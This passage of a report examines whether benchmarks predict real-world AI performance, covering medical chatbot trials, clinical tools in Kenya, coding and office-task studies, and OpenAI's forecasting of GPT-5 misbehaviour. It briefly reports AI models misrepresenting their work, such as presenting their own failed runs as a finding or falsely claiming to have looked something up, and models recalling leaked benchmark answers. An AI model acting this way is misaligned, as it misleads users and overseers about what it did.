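| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

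The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when given the whole scenario, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

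People then did only slightly better at picking out the relevant suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that people listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant.

The models were partly at fault. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Their messages were very similar, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly, and a doctor would probably have asked the other person about that.

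### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues then looked for a test that would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing exam questions. They scored each model on the questions for each scenario, which gave 30 exam scores to compare with 30 results from people. In all 30 comparisons, the exam score was higher than the share of people who named a relevant condition, and in 26 it was higher than the share who chose the right action. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with how well people did. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

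The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap, because some exam scores came from very few questions. There were 40 questions on pneumonia but only six on tinnitus. On six questions, a model that usually gets 80% right would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is enough to hide a moderate correlation.

Three models are too few to show whether a buyer should prefer the one with the highest score. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested without users, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often when people used it. The rank correlation between these two results is −0.5, but with three models, a correlation at least that low would occur by chance half the time.

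Simulated patients seem more promising because they test a conversation instead of an exam answer. A developer instructs one model to play a patient and consult another. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with copies of GPT-4o, told each copy that it had no medical knowledge and should use plain language, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. The figure for conditions was closer to the human participants' result than the models' 94.9% was, but it was still far too high.

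The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real people did only about 3.3 points better on average. For Command R+ the figure was 2 points, with an interval that included zero. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real performance with any of the models.

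One reason may be that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten conversations or in none. Real people given the same scenario varied much more, both in what they mentioned and in how they interpreted the reply.

Newer simulators try to add this variety. *VeriSim* (2026) makes simulated patients communicate less clearly, which reduced the accuracy of Meditron-70B, a medical model, from 78.4% to 62.8%. Human evaluators rated the realism of its conversations 4.05 out of 5 on average. For *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain discharge instructions, two emergency doctors talked to 48 virtual patients and rated how well the patients portrayed traits such as education and memory. But a simulated patient that seems realistic to a doctor may still be a poor predictor of what real patients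 will do. To test that, researchers have to compare simulated results with results from people, as Bean and colleagues did.

Users' opinions were no better as a forecast in this trial. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing an action and did worse at naming conditions, yet afterwards they were more likely to say they would recommend chat models to friends and family for medical purposes.

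### Newer models and more knowledgeable users

None of the participants was ill. A real patient can answer questions about their pain that a written scenario does not cover, but may also be too frightened to describe it well. Most of the conditions were common, so people may recognise them without help. A model might be more useful for a rare disease.

The models were also from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher on the exam questions, but Bean and colleagues did not know whether people using them would do better too. One of the researchers later wrote, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

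Some tests of recent models still don't involve users. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written emergency cases. Such a test can reveal gaps in a model's medical knowledge, but the Oxford models mostly failed at a later stage, when people used them. A Chinese trial that finished in July 2025 should be more informative about users. It enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI-assisted searches for health information with ordinary internet searches, according to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025).

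People with medical training can benefit a great deal from using a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students presumably knew better than the Oxford participants which findings to report and which suggestions to believe. However, the trial used written cases, so it didn't measure whether better diagnoses improved patients' health.

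### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they can ignore the advice.

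In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), staff of Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Using GPT-4.1 as the reviewer gave larger reductions of 19% and 22%. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be chance.

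*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

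The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One busy clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the tool.

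| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70–1.49 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |

The clear gains were in the quality of the notes. The experts judged decisions from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller records can improve their scores without changing the care. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, presents the gains as better decisions, and they may be. The trial found no clear improvement in prescribing or in the handling of high blood pressure and child malnutrition,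 but spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit to patients. With a failure rate of 2.0% and about 4,650 patients in each group, a simple comparison would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 16% reduction in treatment failures, the same proportion as the fall in diagnostic errors in the earlier study. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

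Some good advice also went unused, as it had in Oxford. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

Users' reports from Penda were more favourable than the results for patients. One clinical officer, Njeri, told a reporter that the tool had helped her recognise signs of a heart defect in a baby, and that a specialist then confirmed the defect (Michigan Public, 2026). "That child would have just gone home," she said. Her account may be entirely accurate, since a tool can greatly help a few patients and still have an average effect too small for a trial of this size to detect. The survey covered more clinicians,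 but they could observe their own work much more easily than their patients' recovery.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a stricter check at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after receiving a model's comments. Doctors at the clinic then treated the same patients and compared the plans without knowing which was which, and the patients had laboratory tests for common conditions. According to a summary in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), the health workers preferred the assisted notes but became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

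### Validation records and recalls

A hospital buying a medical device can also consult its documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through a procedure that does not require tests on patients, so the published summaries of some devices mention no clinical validation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether those devices were more likely to be recalled.

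Researchers matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, several more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events, and 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

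This is some of the best evidence that product documentation can forecast problems, since it covers hundreds of products and a measured event, recall. A device's validation status would still be a crude guide for a buyer. If 3% of validated devices were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 8% of unvalidated devices were recalled and about 92% were not.

The link between validation and recalls may not be causal either. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and those companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hurried launches. Large companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use, so if widely sold devices were also less likely to have reported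 validation, some of the apparent effect of validation could be due to sales volume.

The study also divided clearance dates into only two periods. If companies began reporting validation more often in recent years, the validated devices would have had less time to be recalled. Some companies may have validated devices without publishing the results, and some may have fixed faults through software updates that were not labelled as recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault.

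Lee and colleagues recommend requiring prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, or granting clearances that lapse without them. Their results do not show that prospective studies forecast recalls better than tests on past records. Among recalled devices, the average number of recalls was 2.0 for those validated prospectively, 1.9 for those validated on past records and 3.4 for those with no reported validation.

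### Whether a benchmark can justify deployment

In a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify using them on patients. They point out that many models with top scores have done badly at seemingly related clinical tasks, while some with modest scores have brought real benefits. They want more prospective studies and policies that reward developers for doing them.

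Members of the public in Oxford's trial did no better with GPT-4o than without it, while clinical officers in Kenya wrote better notes with it. The model's exam score could not have predicted both results, because the difference came mainly from who used the model and how. In Kenya, the users had medical training, and the tool read their notes and interrupted them when it found a problem.

At the previous year's conference, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) took a more hopeful view in *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They argued that researchers can test whether a medical benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and so build better ones. Licensing exams are also only proxies for human readiness, but Alaa and colleagues note that examiners have refined them over decades. A student who passes has also learned a good deal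 that the exam doesn't test, such as how to question a patient, whereas a model can pass without being able to do this reliably.

Raman and colleagues give the best reply, because they estimate how much improved benchmarks could achieve. In the Oxford trial, the models succeeded at naming conditions 95% of the time when given doctors' scenarios. Success fell to 83% when Raman and colleagues replaced the scenarios with single messages written by participants, and to 64% when they used a full exchange of messages. A benchmark built from real people's messages could therefore have revealed 31 points of the 61-point drop from 95% to 34%. The other 30 points depend on what people do with the answer, which a record of the model's replies cannot show.

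Raman and colleagues acknowledge that these figures come from one trial and would differ in another. The order of the steps also affects how much each contributes to the 31-point total, but not the total itself. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer could find about half the problem before running a trial if it had a benchmark built from real users' messages, which are themselves a record of people's experience.

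Raman and colleagues propose testing in stages. A developer would begin with a benchmark, check it against a small sample of real conversations, and run a trial only for questions that the sample cannot settle. Staged testing answers one objection to Zhang and colleagues' proposal, that trials are slow and models change quickly. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for less than three months, but its results appeared almost a year later, and even 9,691 patients were too few to establish whether the tool prevented treatment failures. A hospital could not repeat such a trial for every new version of a model.

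Drug regulators already accept some quicker measures, such as laboratory results, in place of long trials if researchers have shown that these measures predict how patients fare. A benchmark could be used the same way if its scores predicted patients' outcomes across many models and clinics. Researchers would first need to run the prospective studies that Zhang and colleagues call for, and then check periodically that the relationship still held for newer models.

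## Coding and office tools: test scores, users' impressions and measured results

In 2025, a group of experienced software developers misjudged whether AI sped up or slowed down their work, even though developers seem well placed to judge such tools. Unlike the participants in the Oxford medical trial, they know their field, and they can measure whether a tool saves them time.

### METR's 2025 trial

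METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on their own projects and were paid $150 an hour. They described each of the 246 tasks before starting it, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. In a later update, METR (2026) gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The true slowdown may therefore have been small, but a 20% speedup is far outside that range.

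Benchmark scores were also misleading. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, without help. According to METR, this was partly why the slowdown surprised its researchers and other experts. But a model that solves half of a developer's problems can still slow the developer down. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and the developer spends 35 minutes instructing the model and checking its work. If half the attempts fail and the developer then does those tasks by hand, the average time per task is 65 minutes.

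Coding tools have changed too much since early 2025 for the 19% figure to apply to current ones. The trial is still a useful check on self-reports, because METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same scale.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. In the table, a negative change means tasks took less time with AI, and a speed above 1 means developers worked faster with it.

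| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the results are also biased, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study in which they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

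A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour each on six of them and six hours each on the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 10%.

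Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none. If developers tended to abandon the tasks that were slowest by hand, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

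METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. This assumes developers know roughly where AI helps. Developers in the first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so a refusal to work without AI directly shows only that they expect it to help. METR still believes, partly from conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

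METR now thinks late-2025 tools probably made experienced open-source developers faster, and probably by more than the raw results indicate. It has no reliable estimate of the speedup, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change since early 2025. It's considering shorter trials with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks that the participants don't choose. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.

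### What technical workers report

Surveys are much easier to run because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

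AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Imagine a researcher who spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on analysis, which AI does not speed up, and the other ten using AI to make interactive charts. The charts would have taken 60 hours by hand, so the researcher has done 90 hours of work in 40, or 2.25 times the speed. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the charts and done ten more hours of analysis. If the charts are worth no more than that extra analysis, AI has not increased the value of the week's work.

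A threefold gain in speed means that tasks take 67% less time, but even the most favourable end of the intervals in METR's second trial is a 38% reduction. This doesn't prove that the respondents exaggerated, since they were not the trial's participants, they used newer tools, and the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. There is more reason to doubt their memories of the previous year. The median respondent thought that in March 2025 AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, but developers in METR's first trial, which was under way at the time, were slower with AI.

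METR found other reasons to doubt the self-reported gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may be of a kind that AI helps with less. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

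Most respondents gave fairly consistent answers, and METR removed only 3% of responses for poor quality. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone can report a mistaken impression consistently. The sample may also have overrepresented enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but the question was hypothetical.

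Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments have. But most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, so better tools may explain some of the difference. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, since they might give less biased answers than the workers.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A program marks the answers in a coding benchmark, so the scores do not depend on anyone's impressions. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 problems from real bugs and feature requests in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, and writes a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model has not seen.

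In a real project, the change must also satisfy a maintainer, who decides what goes into the software. In March 2026, METR reported how four maintainers of three of the projects had judged 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

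Maintainers can disagree about a good change, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the best result anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate}}{0.68}$$

A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would thus have an adjusted rate of 50%. The models' average test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate before this correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' answers passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

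METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the corrected gap, because it leaves out any uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points, though still substantial.

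Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the software or did not fix the original problem. Claude 4 Opus's changes passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of them because much of the new code was poor. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would have expected a clear improvement.

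The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The 24 points measure how much a buyer would overestimate the agents by treating a pass on the benchmark as finished work. METR did make the review easier on the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a real project might require them.

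METR also found some evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year. When it counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the trend may not exist.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts check 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

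Some tests reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

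That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass those only by guessing the hidden requirements or already knowing them, it could not score much above 84% without doing so. The best published score was 80.9%, so even a much better model might have scored only a few points higher.

The second reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test material during training. The problems and their solutions are public, and many developers train models on the same open-source projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to extract the answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original human fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

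GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting had appeared in a later version of the software, so it was using knowledge of what the human developers had done. A customer's new problem has no published solution to draw on, so a score that includes such successes will overstate how well the model handles new problems.

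METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the two organisations examined different things. METR had maintainers review answers to 27 problems after those answers had failed the tests, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid answer. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed and checked whether the tests could reject good answers, while METR took answers from three projects and checked whether the tests had actually rejected any good ones. Contamination could also have affected METR's study. A model that remembered the human fix would probably write a change that maintainers liked, so maintainers might accept a smaller share of answers to new problems.

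OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. The company found contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It also pointed to tests that experts write privately and mark by hand. These are expensive, but a model can't have learned the answers from the public internet.

### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on a private set of real tasks from its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

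Epoch judged the models' work by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected the same work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the failures were errors of judgment that a fixed test with one right answer probably wouldn't reveal. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but drew a chart that was too crowded to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where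 the task was clearer.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so it is not necessarily 65% of the way to replacing an employee. If every requirement must be met, the chance of an acceptable result is much lower than the average score. For example, a model with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time.

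| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will fail several at once. But the table shows why scores can rise for a long time with little effect on the number of tasks a company can hand over, and why that number can then rise quickly.

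Epoch had already seen this happen with one task. It removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its own work. Dropping a task once models can do it also makes the average less useful as a record of progress, since the remaining tasks are those models still fail.

Epoch also publishes a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, while Fable 5.1 had 166. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer models in the title, which had taken over the top of the index. None of the six met the standard for employees. The index was a fairly good guide to which models would do best in October, when one of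 its two leaders tied for first on the office tasks. But Epoch could not have told from a model's rank or score on the index whether it could hand the work over to that model.

These tasks came from one small organisation, and its staff set the standard. The Remote Labor Index, a broader test of freelance work, shows similar results. Human evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work on a real project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Better software around the models may explain part of the rise since the first results.

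Both tests measure whether AI can do the whole job alone. A worker who corrects a model's draft could save time even if the model never meets the standard, so a score of 65% is compatible with a large benefit or, as in METR's first trial, a loss.

### Rankings of agents on hidden tasks

A buyer comparing agents may care more about whether the best agent on a public test will also be best on new work than about how high it scored. The industrial maintenance competition that drew 149 teams allows a limited check. The teams used 11 public problems to build agents that dealt with equipment such as chillers, and the organisers then tested the agents on 11 hidden problems involving new kinds of equipment. Every agent used the same language model, so the rankings compared the teams' designs. Teams on the planning track improved the instructions for drawing up a plan, while those on the execution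 track improved how agents carried out a fixed plan.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the rank correlations quoted in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution. The team that led the public execution ranking solved eight of the 11 public problems but only five of the hidden ones. Two other teams each solved five public problems and seven hidden ones.

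The competition report goes too far in concluding that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance, because tests this short produce unstable rankings. The score of an agent that solves about half of all such problems has a standard error of about 15 percentage points on a set of 11. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two sets of scores would correlate at only about 0.3, even if both tests measured the same skill. With 13 teams, a correlation slightly below zero would not be surprising.

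The public planning scores were a better guide to how the entries ranked on the hidden problems than to how high they scored. The average fell from 54.0% on the public problems to 42.7% on the hidden ones. Part of this drop probably came from how the organisers chose entries. Each team could make up to 50 attempts, and the organisers took the one with the best public score, so lucky results raised the public average, much as selective disclosure raises scores on Chatbot Arena. The unfamiliar equipment may also have made the hidden problems harder.

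Even the final ranking depended on arbitrary choices. One measure was supposed to count for 10% of the total, but the organisers recorded it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. A common scale would have swapped the first and second teams. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

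*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes scoring agents on how well they keep their rank when the tasks change, as well as on their average performance. One suggested check is to rank agents on five of the six parts of the maintenance benchmark, which include chillers, hydraulic pumps and rule logic, and see whether the order holds for the sixth. Another is to reword the problems or add irrelevant details. Patel and colleagues have not yet tested the proposed score or decided how much weight to give each part. They also cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so an agent's rank can depend a good deal on the benchmark used.

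### How the mix of tasks changes a score

An accurate score on a long, uncontaminated benchmark can still mislead a buyer whose work differs from the test. Gans (2026) models this problem in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. AI systems are good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. A benchmark averages performance across tasks in fixed proportions, while each organisation has its own mix of tasks. Gans shows that a system will do worse in use than on the benchmark when the organisation mostly needs tasks the system handles badly.

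If $s_i$ is the success rate on task type $i$, $b_i$ is that type's share of the benchmark and $w_i$ is its share of the buyer's work, the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{result in use} - \text{benchmark score} = \sum_i (w_i - b_i)s_i$$

A coding tool might succeed at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of tasks that require changes across a large program. It would score 80% on a benchmark with 80% routine tasks and 20% large changes, but would succeed only 55% of the time at a company whose work is 30% routine and 70% large changes. A rival tool that succeeds at 75% of both kinds of task would score lower on the benchmark but succeed more often at the company.

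| Mix of routine tasks and large changes | First tool | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 80% and 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Company: 30% and 70% | 55% | 75% |

The benchmark ranks the first tool higher, but the company should buy the rival tool. The first tool is the better choice only if routine tasks make up more than 70% of the work. Adding more questions with the same mix of tasks would make the benchmark score more precise but no more useful to this company.

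When GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch's index with 166, for example, Fable 5.1 was second with 164. But Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. GPT-6 Astra owed its overall lead partly to mathematics, which may matter little to a company that only wants help with code.

Gans argues that developers should therefore publish separate results for each type of task, so that buyers can apply their own weights. A company would need to find out how its staff spend their time, which it may not know. In the example, it could then improve how the tool handles large changes or have someone check them more carefully, and leave the routine tasks alone. Mistakes can also be more serious on one type of task than on another, so the weights should reflect how serious the mistakes are as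 well as the number of tasks.

User reviews have the same weakness. If most reviewers of the first tool do routine work, their honest praise may mislead a company that needs large changes. A review that describes what the person used the tool for would help the company more than an average rating, just as scores for each task type would help more than a single benchmark score.

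## Forecasting misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series

OpenAI has used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues had unreleased models answer messages from these conversations, a method called deployment simulation, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour after release. They also compared this method with two others: a test made of difficult prompts, and the assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one did.

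### Replaying old conversations

The researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to check a train time, and it pretended to have looked it up. The researchers would remove that reply and give GPT-5.4 the same request to see whether it pretends too.

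An automated audit then searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers write instructions for recognising each kind, and a grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies them to the simulated replies. The share it flags is the forecast. After release, the grader applies the same instructions to replies from real use, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The grader looked for 20 faults. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to become dependent on the assistant. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

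The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The simulation also stops after a single reply, though early trials with longer simulated conversations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Difficult prompts and the previous record

OpenAI usually tests its models on real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, but the grader later found harassment in only about 63 of every 100,000 replies to real users.

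To turn these scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues assumed that, for each fault,

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the share of difficult prompts on which a model misbehaved and $q$ is its misbehaviour rate in use. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the three earlier models, then entered GPT-5.4's score. A line through only three points is fragile, and this test covers only nine of the 20 faults.

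The previous record needs no such conversion. It simply takes GPT-5.2's rates in use as the forecast for GPT-5.4, and it covers every fault.

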